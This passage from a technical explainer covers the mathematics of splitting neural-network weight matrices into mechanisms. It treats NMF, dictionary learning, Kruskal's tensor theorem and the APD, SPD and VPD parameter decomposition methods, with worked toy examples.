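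Finding the best fit is also hard. NMF algorithms improve A and B in small steps and can get stuck. Guo and Holy built an 8 by 8 matrix from four known components, and a standard algorithm needed about 10,000 steps to recover them. After 100 steps, its answer was still substantially wrong. *Nonnegative Low-rank Matrix Recovery Can Have Spurious Local Minima* (Zhang, 2026) proves that spare components don't always prevent an algorithm from getting stuck. Its example is a matrix with one large block of 1s and at least one separate single entry. An algorithm can reach a state in which every component describes the large block, none describes the single entry, and no small change improves the fit. Such a matrix exists for any k, provided the large block has more than k rows.

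### Weights with negative entries

Trained weights usually have both signs, and ordinary NMF can't represent negative numbers. The pentagon matrix has four negative entries, which account for 51 per cent of the sum of its squared entries. The best approximation NMF can give replaces those four entries with zeros. Ordinary NMF therefore fails on Braun and colleagues' example however many components it uses.

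One remedy is to write W as P − N, where P holds the positive entries and N the sizes of the negative ones, and to stack P on top of N. The pentagon becomes a 4 × 5 matrix of rank 4, so an exact NMF needs four components instead of two. Stacking raises the upper bound from min(m1, m2) to min(2·m1, m2). For the 40-feature toy model, the new bound is 20, which is still too low.

The extra rows are sometimes enough for NMF to recover every mechanism. Elhage and colleagues found four features arranged in two opposite pairs. If those pairs lie along the axes, stacking gives each feature its own row. The stacked matrix is then an identity matrix with its rows reordered, and its only exact NMF with four components consists of the four mechanisms. SVD returns only two components for the same W.

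Rotating the hidden space by 45 degrees leaves WᵀW unchanged, so the network's output is the same for every input. But the stacked matrix becomes the earlier 4 by 4 matrix, apart from scale and order, which NMF can factorise exactly in two ways. The choice of axes determines which entries are negative, so it can change the result of NMF even when it doesn't change the network's behaviour. SVD doesn't have this problem, because its components rotate with the space.

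The other remedy is semi-NMF, which lets A have entries of either sign and keeps only B non-negative. Every column of W must then be a sum of the directions in A with non-negative weights. Two directions can't produce all five columns of the pentagon, because their non-negative sums cover less than half the plane. Three directions 120 degrees apart can produce them, however the three are rotated. An exact semi-NMF of the pentagon therefore needs three components, one more than min(m1, m2). For any matrix, one more component than the rank is enough. With k = 5, semi-NMF can return the five mechanisms by setting A = W and B = I, but here too they are one exact answer among infinitely many.

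NMF can always reproduce a weight matrix with no negative entries exactly using min(m1, m2) components. A good fit is therefore no evidence that NMF has found all the mechanisms when there are more than min(m1, m2) of them. A user can ask for more components, but needs some criterion besides the fit to tell the mechanisms from other components that also fit the matrix.

### What interpretability researchers have factorised

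Braun and colleagues cite two articles from 2021 as examples of NMF on weights. Both studied image-recognition networks, in which a neuron's weights form a grid, with one number at each position for every channel of the previous layer. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used NMF to reduce the many numbers at each position to three. They call the method one-sided NMF, presumably because only one of the two matrices has to be non-negative. They displayed the three numbers as red, green and blue to show the spatial pattern of a neuron's weights at a glance.

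*Weight Banding* (Petrov et al., 2021) used NMF to show a uniform pattern of horizontal bands in the last layer of some neural networks. Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a short review of the article, quotes the procedure, which reduced the previous layer's channels to three and mapped them to colours. The bands appeared in three well-known networks but not in AlexNet, which lacks the averaging step that the others have near the end.

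Voss and colleagues came closer to looking for mechanisms when they factorised the connections from an earlier layer to six related neurons, which respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and its absence on the other. Two components, one for fine detail and one for its absence, explained much about all six neurons. The components included both excitatory weights and inhibitory ones, which are negative.

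In all these cases the researchers wanted two or three components that summarise many weights, not a list of every mechanism, so the limit of min(m1, m2) did not affect them. Voss and colleagues reported other drawbacks. For neurons that detect boundaries, one component mixed detectors for opposite transitions, from fine to coarse and from coarse to fine. The components also no longer line up with the neurons to which the network applies its nonlinear function, and analysing each neuron with its own set of components makes it hard to understand the whole network.

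### Semi-NMF on activations

More recent work has mostly applied factorisation to activations instead of weights. Activations can be negative too, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that preprocessing them for ordinary NMF may distort their structure. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) uses semi-NMF for this reason, and adds a penalty to keep few concepts active in each sample.

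The most detailed test comes from Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*. They studied the MLP layers of language models, which sit between the attention heads. They recorded the activity of a layer's neurons on many pieces of text in a table with one row per neuron and one column per piece. They then used semi-NMF to write each column as a sum of k patterns with non-negative coefficients. A pattern is a group of neurons that are active together, with positive or negative weights. To keep the groups small, the algorithm set all but the largest weights in each pattern to zero.

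The experiments used k from 100 to 400 on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. A language model described each pattern from the texts that activated it most, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. More than three quarters of the patterns responded more strongly to the fitting sentences. The scores were similar to or better than those of large published sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that learn to express activations as sparse sums of directions. They were clearly better than those of sparse autoencoders with the same training data and number of directions.

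Shafran and colleagues also tested whether the patterns affect what a model writes. They gave Llama and Gemma the words "I think that", amplified one pattern at a time, and collected 112 continuations at different strengths and signs. Another language model scored each continuation for how well it expressed the concept and how fluent it was. At their best settings, the semi-NMF patterns outscored the sparse autoencoders in every layer tested. They often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts the average activations on neutral sentences from those on sentences about the concept. On 50 examples, the language model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human ratings.

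In an experiment on weekdays, the patterns for the seven days shared a core of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the core in GPT-2 Large raised the model's scores for all seven day names by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised the score for that day's name and lowered the scores for most of the others. For example, amplifying Thursday's own neurons raised the score for "Thursday" by 4.5 and lowered the score for "Saturday" by 1.7, although it also raised the score for "Wednesday" slightly.

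These results are good evidence that non-negative combinations can pick out groups of neurons with recognisable effects. They aren't direct evidence about splitting a weight matrix into mechanisms, because the table records what the neurons did on particular texts. The experiments also didn't use more components than dimensions, since 400 is far fewer than the thousands of neurons in such a layer. Shafran and colleagues tried three ways of starting the algorithm and got similar scores from each, but different patterns can produce similar scores. They leave larger k to future work, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) finds that systematic comparisons at large scale remain limited.

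### When NMF finds the true parts

Donoho and Stodden asked when an exact NMF must give the right answer. They treat each image as a point whose coordinates are its pixel values, all zero or more. The parts that NMF finds span a cone, the set of all their sums with non-negative weights. The cone must contain every image and have no points with negative coordinates. If all pixel values are strictly positive, the cone can be slightly wider or narrower and still meet both conditions, so the answer is never unique. Images with many zeros leave less room to change the cone.

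Donoho and Stodden give three conditions under which, as they state the result, any exact NMF with the right number of components returns the true parts. Every image must be a non-negative sum of parts. Each part must have a nonzero pixel that is zero in all the other parts. The collection must also contain every combination of the parts' positions.

To test this, they drew 256 pictures of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions. Lee and Seung's algorithm recovered all 16 limb positions. The only flaw was a faint copy of the torso in several of them. The torso is in every picture, which breaks the conditions, and the components for one limb can include the torso and reproduce the pictures just as well as a separate torso component would.

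The rank of this collection is only 13. Each limb is in exactly one position at a time, so its four on-off values always add up to 1, which makes three of the 16 values redundant. NMF therefore found more parts than the rank in practice as well as in theory.

The uniqueness result needs a stronger condition than the three given. In the smallest case, two limbs with two positions each give four pictures and four parts. With one pixel per part, the pictures form the earlier 4 by 4 matrix, which meets all three conditions but still has two exact factorisations. For each part, the proof requires three linearly independent pictures that lack it, but here only two do.

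Even a corrected theorem of this kind wouldn't cover the case Braun and colleagues had in mind. If each part has its own pixel, there are at least as many pixels as parts. If every combination of positions occurs, and each limb has at least two positions, there are at least as many pictures as parts. So the number of parts can't exceed min(m1, m2).

Chemists have studied what happens when the smallest exact NMF is the wrong one. They record in a table how much light a reacting mixture absorbs at many wavelengths and times, then try to factorise the table into each substance's spectrum and its concentration over time. Andersons and colleagues simulated two independent reactions, in which A turns into B and C turns into D. There are four substances, but the total amount of A and B stays constant, as does that of C and D. The table therefore has rank 3, and its non-negative rank is also 3.

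An exact NMF with three components exists, but it suggests a different reaction, in which X turns into Y and Y into Z. The supposed intermediate Y rises from zero, peaks and disappears, although no substance in the simulation does this. Its curve has the shape of the amount of A minus the amount of C. The fit is exact and the curves look plausible, so someone with only the table would have no reason to suspect a fourth substance.

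Andersons and colleagues could rule out the false reaction only by adding information. Knowing that each concentration only rises or only falls eliminates every solution with three components. A second experiment that starts with twice as much A and the same amount of C also works, because it raises the rank of the combined table to 4. Doubling both A and C would leave the rank at 3.

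## If more components are allowed, why does the matrix alone not determine them?

With five components allowed, the five mechanisms are one possible decomposition of the pentagon's W, but infinitely many other sets of five rank-one matrices also add up to W. Nearly all of them are unrelated to how the network works, and nothing in W distinguishes the mechanisms from the others. Rhodes (2009), in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, calls this non-uniqueness well known for every matrix of rank two or more.

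### Every basis gives a split

Take five input vectors h₁ to h₅ that have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Mathematicians call such a set an orthonormal basis. Every input is the sum of its parts along these five vectors, so

```
W = (W h₁) h₁ᵀ + (W h₂) h₂ᵀ + … + (W h₅) h₅ᵀ
```

Each term reads the direction h_c and writes W h_c. The terms sum to exactly W for every orthonormal basis. With the standard basis, where h_c has a 1 in place c and zeros elsewhere, the terms are the mechanisms Z(1) to Z(5). If h₁ and h₂ are instead the right singular vectors and the other three are directions that W sends to zero, those three terms vanish and the remaining two are the SVD components.

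For a basis that mixes the features, subtract 0.4 from every entry of the standard basis vectors:

```
h₁ = ( 0.6, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4)
h₂ = (−0.4,  0.6, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4)   and so on
```

These vectors also have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Since the five columns of the pentagon sum to zero, W h_c is still w_c. The new components therefore write in the same directions as the mechanisms, but each reads all five features.

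When only feature 1 is on, the hidden vector is 0.6 w₁ − 0.4 (w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + w₅), which equals w₁ as it should. To see how many components are needed, we remove some of them on both sides of the model and keep the bias of −0.309. The other four outputs stay at zero in every case below.

| Components removed | Output for feature 1 |
|---|---|
| none | 0.691 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2, or 5 | 1.098 |
| 3, or 4 | 0.204 |
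| 2 and 3 together | 0.710 |

Removing any single component changes the output a lot, but removing components 2 and 3 together changes it very little because the two errors nearly cancel. Bushnaq and colleagues test every combination of removals because of cases like this, where two parts can be removed together but not separately, and both still matter. By that test, the mixed split needs all five components on this input and, by symmetry, on every other input with one active feature. The mechanisms need one, and SVD, as shown earlier, needs two for at least four of the five features.

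### Counting the free numbers

A rank-one matrix with two rows and five columns is the product of a column of 2 numbers and a row of 5, so five such matrices are described by 35 numbers. Doubling the column and halving the row leaves the product unchanged, so one number per matrix is redundant, which removes 5. The five matrices must sum to W, which has 10 entries and so gives 10 equations, leaving 35 − 5 − 10 = 20 free numbers.

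Any five linearly independent read directions, at right angles or not, can be the rows of a matrix B. The write vectors must then be the columns of W B⁻¹, so the only freedom is in the choice of read directions. Ignoring length, a direction in five dimensions has 4 free numbers, so five directions have 20. Knowing that the read directions are at right angles adds one condition for each of the 10 pairs, which still leaves 10 free numbers. Without that condition, the toy model with 40 features has 40 × 39 = 1,560 free numbers.

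With two terms, the same calculation leaves only 2 free numbers. SVD's two right-angle rules remove them, which is consistent with SVD being unique when the singular values differ. The many exact NMF solutions in the previous section come from the freedom that longer sums allow, with the factors restricted to be non-negative.

### Why not simply take the columns?

In the toy model, splitting W into its columns recovers the mechanisms without any search, because each input coordinate is one feature. Inside a larger network, a matrix receives the output of earlier layers, and features can arrive along directions that are neither aligned with the coordinate axes nor at right angles to each other.

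Consider this matrix:

```
M = [ 1   −0.75 ]
    [ 0    1.25 ]
```

Suppose that two features arrive along the coordinate axes, as in the toy model. The mechanisms are then the two columns of M. Now suppose that an earlier layer sends feature 1 along (1, 0) and feature 2 along (0.6, 0.8). M turns the first vector into (1, 0) and the second into (0, 1), so it separates the two features. The first row of M responds only to feature 1, and the second only to feature 2. The mechanisms are now the rows:

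```
[ 1   −0.75 ]         [ 0   0    ]
[ 0    0    ]   and   [ 0   1.25 ]
```

The weight matrix M is the same in both networks, but its mechanisms differ. No method that uses only M can be right in both cases, however many components it is allowed. A method also needs some information about the rest of the network or about the inputs.

### Sparse use across many inputs

One source of such information is a large collection of activation vectors. Suppose that each vector y is a sum of a few directions from an unknown list,

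```
y = F x
```

where the columns of F are m directions in a space of n dimensions, and x has at most k non-zero entries. Sparse dictionary learning looks for F and the x's when only the y's are known, and the list of directions is the dictionary. Several theorems give conditions under which only one dictionary fits.

The simplest case is k = 1. In the pentagon example, suppose we record the hidden vector for each of the five features on its own, and someone proposes five directions such that each hidden vector needs only one of them. Each hidden vector must then lie along a proposed direction, and no two can share one, because no two of the pentagon's columns are parallel. The proposed directions are therefore the true ones, apart from their order and scale, so five vectors are enough for five features. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data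 from subsamples?*, use this argument for any number of directions.

For larger k, the result requires F to meet the spark condition, meaning that no two different x's with at most k non-zero entries produce the same y. If F has at least 2k directions, this means that any 2k of them are linearly independent. If the data also contain k + 1 randomly drawn vectors for every choice of k directions, then with probability one, any other dictionary with m directions that reproduces all the data using at most k directions per vector is the same as F, up to order and scale.

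*On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) had already proved uniqueness for sufficiently sparse data. According to Hillar and Sommer, that theorem needs the same number of vectors but also assumes that the rival dictionary meets the spark condition and that its x's are as varied as the true ones. Hillar and Sommer remove those assumptions.

In the pentagon's plane, at most two directions can be linearly independent, so the theorem covers only k = 1. Recovery fails at k = 2 because, as we saw, features 1 and 3 together produce the same hidden vector as a weaker feature 2. With 10 hidden dimensions, k can be as large as 5. For 40 features and k = 2, there are 780 pairs, so 2,340 vectors are enough. For k = 5, the same formula gives almost four million. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer note that computer experiments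 often succeed with less data.

The theorem does not limit how overcomplete the dictionary may be. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) show in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that almost every matrix F meets the spark condition once n is at least 2k. Checking a particular matrix is NP-hard, however, so no fast general method is known. The paper also shows that if the noise is small enough and the data are varied enough, the error in the recovered directions is at most proportional to the noise.

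Their theorem is also useful when nobody knows the right number of directions. The number needs some upper limit, since otherwise each data vector could have its own direction, but the limit can be higher than the true number. Suppose 40 directions are arranged in a ring, and each data vector combines two neighbours. If someone fits 45 directions to enough such data, the theorem guarantees that at least 35 of the true ones are among them, up to an error set by the noise.

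The guarantee applies to any dictionary that fits the data, but it doesn't mean that an algorithm will find one. Hillar and Sommer leave that question open. There is also a gap between finding directions in activations and splitting a weight matrix. If F is square and invertible, the gap is easy to close. Let g_c be row c of F⁻¹, which responds to feature c and to no other. Then

```
M = (M f₁) g₁ᵀ + (M f₂) g₂ᵀ + …
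```

where f_c is column c of F. This is the right split of the two-by-two matrix above, provided that each feature has one mechanism.

If there are more features than input dimensions, F has no inverse. The formula still gives an exact split for any matrix G with F G = I, but there are many such matrices. For five features in two dimensions, G has 10 entries and must satisfy 4 equations, which leaves 6 free numbers. So someone who knew all five feature directions exactly would still have to choose what each component reads.

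### A third index

A weight matrix is a table with two indices, row and column. A table with three or more indices is called a tensor. With a third index, the split into rank-one terms can be unique even when there are more terms than the table has rows, columns or layers. Each rank-one term is now built from three vectors a, b and c, and its entry in position (i, j, k) is a_i b_j c_k.

Joseph Kruskal proved in 1977 when a sum of r such terms is unique. His condition uses what is now known as the Kruskal rank of a list of vectors, the largest number j such that every j of them are linearly independent. This is stricter than ordinary rank, which asks only for some j independent vectors. As Rhodes states the theorem, the split is unique up to order and scale if

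```
K(a) + K(b) + K(c) ≥ 2r + 2
```

where K(a), K(b) and K(c) are the Kruskal ranks of the r vectors in each position. *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) adds to its statement of the theorem that no sum with fewer than r terms gives the same tensor.

The smallest case with more terms than any dimension is a 4 × 4 × 4 tensor with five terms. Take the four standard basis vectors e₁ to e₄ and s = (1, 1, 1, 1), and use the same vector in all three positions of each term:

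```
T = e₁⊗e₁⊗e₁ + e₂⊗e₂⊗e₂ + e₃⊗e₃⊗e₃ + e₄⊗e₄⊗e₄ + s⊗s⊗s
```

The sign ⊗ stands for the product just described. T has a 2 in the four positions (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2), (3, 3, 3) and (4, 4, 4), and a 1 in the other sixty. Any four of the five vectors are linearly independent, so all three Kruskal ranks are 4. Their sum is 12, which equals 2 × 5 + 2, so these five terms are the only way to write T as a sum of five rank-one terms.

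Summing T along its third index gives a 4 × 4 matrix with 5 on the diagonal and 4 everywhere else. Summing the five terms in the same way splits this matrix into five parts, but this is no longer the only such split. By the earlier count, the five parts have 40 numbers, and subtracting 5 rescalings and 16 equations leaves 19 free. For T, the five terms have 60 numbers, and subtracting 10 rescalings leaves 50 to satisfy 64 equations. The split of T was unique because of differences between its layers, which are lost when the layers are added together.

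A simpler case explains why these differences help. Each layer of a tensor is a matrix built from the same a's and b's, with different strengths:

```
S₁ = A D₁ Bᵀ     S₂ = A D₂ Bᵀ
```

The columns of A and B are the a's and b's, and the diagonal matrices D₁ and D₂ hold the strengths. If A, B and D₂ are invertible, then S₁ S₂⁻¹ = A D₁ D₂⁻¹ A⁻¹. This matrix therefore stretches each a without turning it, and if the stretch factors all differ, it turns every other direction. Rhodes proves the full theorem by projecting away enough terms that a similar argument works on the rest.

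We can also use Kruskal's condition to calculate how much extra information would be enough to identify the pentagon's five mechanisms. If we had several versions of W, each with the same mechanisms at different strengths, the Kruskal ranks of the write directions, read directions and strengths would have to sum to at least 12 for the condition to hold. The write directions have Kruskal rank 2, because any two are linearly independent but no three are. The read directions have Kruskal rank 5. The strengths must therefore contribute another 5, which requires at least five versions whose strengths vary independently. For 40 features in 10 dimensions, the condition requires at least 32 versions.

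A trained network has only one copy of W, so the third index has to come from another source. One option is the network's derivatives, which measure how its outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. The survey *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that methods using these derivatives inherit the uniqueness of tensor decompositions. Most of the results it describes are for two-layer networks, and the link to standard decompositions does not hold in deeper ones.

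For a tensor with n entries along each side, Kruskal's condition can hold for up to 3n/2 − 1 terms, as *Kruskal's theorem* (2009) notes. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) proves uniqueness in some cases that fail it. Proving that a decomposition is unique does not by itself provide a way to find it. *An efficient uniqueness theorem for overcomplete tensor decomposition* (2024) gives algorithms along with its uniqueness theorem, and its conditions hold for typical tensors with n to 4n/3 terms. For n = 30, that is up to 40 terms, compared with 44 under Kruskal's condition.

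### The effect on the output

We can also choose a split by what its parts do to the network's output. For the hand-made pentagon, this determines the split completely. We require that whenever one feature is on at full strength, a single component reproduces the network's output, and that removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, doesn't change that output.

Let p be the hidden vector when feature j is on, after some such removal. Because the model uses the same matrix to encode and decode, its output for feature j before the bias is the squared length of p. This must always equal 1, so p must stay on the unit circle. But if a removable component contributes anything to p, removing it gradually moves p along a straight line, and no stretch of a straight line lies on a circle. The removable components therefore contribute nothing to p, so they don't read feature j.

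Each feature, then, has exactly one component that reads it. No component can read two features, because it would write them in parallel directions, and no two columns of the pentagon are parallel. So the components must be Z(1) to Z(5). We don't need to assume that there are five, since any extra component would read no feature and so be zero.

This proof assumes that the columns are not parallel. Like the earlier check of Z(1), it also assumes that outputs are exact and that each input has one active feature. Braun and colleagues and Bushnaq and colleagues train their decompositions to keep the output nearly unchanged while using few components. They support this approach with experiments, and it lacks the kind of uniqueness guarantee that dictionary learning and tensors have. However, it is the only one of the three that directly tests whether the network uses a part of its weights.

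Minimising the number of active components per input can fail to separate mechanisms that share a read or write direction, even in theory. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a toy network that fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers 21 neurons wide, with only one circuit active at a time. The circuits form groups of eight that share the same source neurons or the same target neurons, so the sum of a group is still a rank-one matrix. That sum is needed exactly when any of its eight circuits is needed. Eight merged components and 64 separate ones therefore both require one component per input, so the count gives no reason to prefer the 64.

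Bushnaq and colleagues penalise components that are needed often, which favours the separate circuits, but they say they are not confident that this penalty is the best choice. They also saw signs of merging in some of their decompositions. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed strongly along the read direction and the other when it pointed strongly against it.

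## How do parameter decomposition methods find more components than the rank?

Parameter decomposition methods score a split of the network's weights by how its parts affect the output. They don't require the parts to be at right angles, so the rank doesn't limit how many there can be. The first such method was Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues published in January 2025. Bushnaq and colleagues followed in June 2025 with Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), which takes less compute and needs less tuning. In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues adapted SPD to a small language model and called the result adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD).

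All three methods leave the original network unchanged and train a set of components alongside it. Training adjusts the components in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far they are from having the properties we want.

### The ceiling in parameter space

A network's weights, written as one long list, are a single point in a space with one dimension per weight. A component is another point in this parameter space. For one m1 by m2 weight matrix, the space has m1 × m2 dimensions, so up to m1 × m2 components can be linearly independent. The toy model with 40 features has a 10 by 40 matrix. The matrix's rank is at most 10, but its parameter space has 400 dimensions, more than enough for 40 mechanisms.

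A two-by-two matrix shows how rank-one components can outnumber the rank without being redundant:

```
[ 2  1 ]   [ 1  0 ]   [ 0  0 ]   [ 1  1 ]
[ 1  2 ] = [ 0  0 ] + [ 0  1 ] + [ 1  1 ]
```

The three components read and write along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). These directions are overcomplete in the plane because the third is the sum of the other two, but the component matrices are linearly independent because only the third has non-zero entries off the diagonal. A fourth component with a single 1 in the top right corner would also be independent of these three, but a fifth could not be independent of all four because a 2×2 matrix has only four entries.

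Braun and colleagues make the same distinction between the toy model's write directions and its mechanisms. The distinction matters because if the components are independent and we know them up to scale, only one set of strengths makes them add up to W. If some weighted sum of the components were zero, we could change their strengths in those proportions and still get W.

Braun and colleagues expect there to be fewer mechanisms than parameters, citing earlier theoretical work by Bushnaq and Mendel. The methods don't enforce this limit. In one run on the pentagon, Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD 20 subcomponents for a matrix with ten entries, and all but five shrank to a negligible size.

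### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

APD starts from the idea of a shortest description. Suppose that for every input we must list the components that the network uses. Naming one of C components takes log₂ C bits, and Braun and colleagues add α bits for each unit of rank in the component. The length for one input is

```
length = sum over active components of (log₂ C + α · rank)
```

where the rank of a component is the total over all the network's matrices. The table applies this formula to the hand-made pentagon and averages over the five inputs with a single active feature.

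| Split of W | Components | Active per input | Rank in use | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W as one component | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2α |
| SVD | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 + 1.8α |
| Five columns | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 + α |
| Mixed basis of the previous section | 5 | 5 | 5 | 11.6 + 5α |

SVD averages 1.8 active components because four of the five features need both SVD components. It never gives the shortest description. Splitting W into its five columns is shortest when α is above 2.3, and leaving W whole is shortest below that. For the model with 40 features, a single component would have rank 10, so the columns give a shorter description than the whole matrix once α exceeds 0.6. The number of components therefore depends on a trade-off, and Braun and colleagues treat α as a setting for how finely to divide the network.

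Counts and ranks change in jumps, which gradual training can't follow, so APD replaces them with three smoother losses:

```
faithfulness = average of (original weight − sum of components)²
minimality   = distance between the original output
               and the output of the top k components
simplicity   = sum of sᵖ over the singular values s
               of the active components, with p below 1
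```

A training step begins by running the original network on an input and computing the gradient, which measures how much each output would change if each weight changed slightly. APD then estimates the effect of removing component P_c by its attribution:

```
A_c = √( average over outputs of (gradient of that output · P_c)² )
```

The method keeps the k components with the largest attributions, adds them up, and runs the network again with only this sum as its weights. The difference between the two outputs gives the minimality loss. Training then adjusts the components to reduce all three losses together.

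The simplicity loss is based on the Schatten norm. It raises each component's singular values to a small power p and adds them up. The small power makes the nonzero singular values count almost equally, so the sum approximates the rank. With p = 0.5, the sum is 2.51 for the whole pentagon matrix and 1 for a single column. This loss is needed because a single component equal to W already has perfect faithfulness and minimality. APD uses singular values only to measure how complicated each component is, so the components can overlap at any angle, provided a few simple ones reproduce the output.

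The gradient only roughly predicts the effect of removing a mechanism. In the pentagon with feature 1 on, it predicts that removing Z(1) would lower the first output by 2, but the output actually falls by 0.691. The prediction is too large because the output depends on the square of the column's length and the ReLU stops the output from falling below zero. The ranking is still correct here, since the other four mechanisms have an attribution of zero if we take the slope of the ReLU at zero to be zero. Braun and colleagues warn that gradients can be more misleading in attention heads that put nearly all their attention on one word, because small changes to the weights there have almost no effect.

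APD also removes all the inactive components at once. It doesn't directly train the components to pass the stricter test of partial removals. Braun and colleagues considered this test to require too much compute, and used attributions to estimate whether the components would pass.

Memory use was another obstacle. Each component has as many numbers as the original network has parameters, so storing 1,000 components takes 1,000 times as much memory. In the worst case, where the number of components grows in proportion to the number of parameters, memory use grows with the square of the network's size.

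Choosing k is difficult even in a toy model. Braun and colleagues define k as the average number of active components per input over a batch, so some inputs can have more active components than others. In a network that computes 100 functions, each active 1 per cent of the time, an average of one function is active per input. They set k to 1.28 so that a batch would rarely have more active functions than available components. But the extra components led APD to spread some functions over several components. Lowering k to 1 reduced this spreading, but more components then implemented two complete functions. In a real network, nobody would know the average number of active functions in advance.

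### Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

SPD avoids the memory cost by building each subcomponent from one column vector and one row vector:

```
W ≈ u₁ v₁ᵀ + u₂ v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ
```

The user chooses the number of subcomponents, C, which can exceed min(m1, m2), the largest rank the matrix can have. Because every subcomponent has rank one by construction, Bushnaq and colleagues drop the simplicity loss. For the toy model with 40 features, 40 subcomponents hold 2,000 numbers, while 40 full components hold 16,000.

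They also replace k and the gradient attributions with causal importance. This is a number g_c between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. A subcomponent with g_c = 1 must stay whole on that input, while one with g_c = 0 can shrink by any amount without changing the output. SPD tests these numbers by multiplying each subcomponent by a random mask:

```
m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c      with r_c random between 0 and 1
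masked W = m₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + m₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + … + m_C u_C v_Cᵀ
```

The mask is thus uniformly random between g_c and 1. Each run of the masked network applies one combination of whole and partial removals, and any combination could come up over many runs.

It would take far too long to measure the importances directly, so SPD trains a very small network for each subcomponent to predict them. The only input to this small network is v_c · a, the amount of the read direction in the activation vector a that reaches the matrix. The total loss is

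```
loss = faithfulness
     + β₁ · output error with every matrix masked
     + β₂ · average output error with one matrix masked at a time
     + β₃ · sum of g_cᵖ
```

Masking all the matrices at once gives a noisy signal, so Bushnaq and colleagues add the error measured with one matrix masked at a time. The last term, the importance loss, stops the small networks from predicting an importance of 1 for every subcomponent on every input, which would mean the masks never removed anything.

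### One training step on the pentagon

Suppose that SPD has already found the five columns of the hand-made pentagon, but its predicted importance for the first is still too low. The input has feature 1 on at full strength. One set of random draws might give these masks:

| Subcomponent | Importance g | Random r | Mask m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
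| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

We use the masked matrix on both sides of the model, as in the earlier checks. The hidden vector is 0.7 w₁, and the values before the bias are (0.490, 0.173, −0.057, −0.283, 0.065). After the bias of −0.309 and the ReLU, the output is (0.181, 0, 0, 0, 0). The original network gives (0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0), so the average squared error is 0.052.

The first mask causes all of the error. Raising g₁ slightly reduces the error by 0.214 per unit of g₁ and, with p = 1, increases the importance loss by β₃ per unit. If β₁ is 1 and we ignore the other error term, this step therefore raises g₁ whenever β₃ is below 0.214. The other four importances stay at zero because their masks caused no error. The faithfulness loss is zero because the columns add up to W.

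Over many such steps, g₁ settles just below 1, at about 0.98 when β₃ = 0.01. Raising it further would increase the importance penalty by more than it reduced the error. A much larger β₃ would push the importances well below 1 and leave a large output error.

Five components can do better than two on the same losses. Suppose SPD used the horizontal and vertical components of the SVD, and gave only the horizontal one an importance of 1 when feature 3 was on. With a mask of 0.5 on the vertical component, the output would be (0, 0, 0.432, 0.259, 0) instead of (0, 0, 0.691, 0, 0). Both components must therefore have an importance of 1 for feature 3, as they must for every feature that doesn't lie on an axis. The total importance per input averages 1.8 for the two SVD components and 1 for the five columns.

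This reward doesn't lead SPD to split mechanisms endlessly. If we cut Z(1) into two equal halves, both are fully needed when feature 1 is on, so the total importance rises from 1 to 2. In methods that penalise the strength of an activation, some penalties favour splitting. With a squared penalty, one direction at strength 1 has a penalty of 1, but two copies at strength 0.5 have a total penalty of only 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues believe this difference is why SPD also works with p above 1.

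### Masks that do the most damage

Random masks test typical removals, but the worst removals can change the output much more. Suppose 50 unimportant subcomponents each add 0.01 to an output and another 50 each add −0.01, so that their effects cancel. Uniformly random masks typically change the output by about 0.03. A mask that keeps all the positive contributions and removes all the negative ones changes it by 0.5.

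In a network with thousands of subcomponents, random sampling would almost never find such a combination. Bushnaq and colleagues found that after training with random masks alone, they could choose masks that made the reconstruction worse than random masks did. VPD therefore adds an adversary, a second optimiser that adjusts the r values to make the output error as large as possible. After each adjustment, it resets any value outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest limit. It can't reduce a subcomponent with an importance of 1, because the mask formula keeps that subcomponent fully active whatever its r value.

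An adversary that could choose the r values separately for each input would be too strict a test. In theoretical models of superposition, each inactive circuit adds a little noise, which is harmless because it mostly cancels. An adversary could line up this noise for one input, as in the example of the 100 subcomponents, and make every inactive circuit look important. Bushnaq and colleagues want to catch faults that affect many inputs, so when they evaluate a decomposition, they make all texts in a batch share the same r values. In training, they carry one set of r values over from batch to batch, which takes less compute than starting afresh, and update it three times per step. They have not settled how much robustness to require.

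VPD also keeps the random masks, weighted equally with the adversarial ones. The random masks prevent training from stalling early on and from concentrating on the worst cases at the expense of ordinary ones.

Another change concerns faithfulness. SPD's subcomponents add up to W only approximately, and the missing part could contain something the network uses. VPD makes the missing part an explicit remainder component for each matrix:

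```
Δ = W − (u₁ v₁ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ)
```

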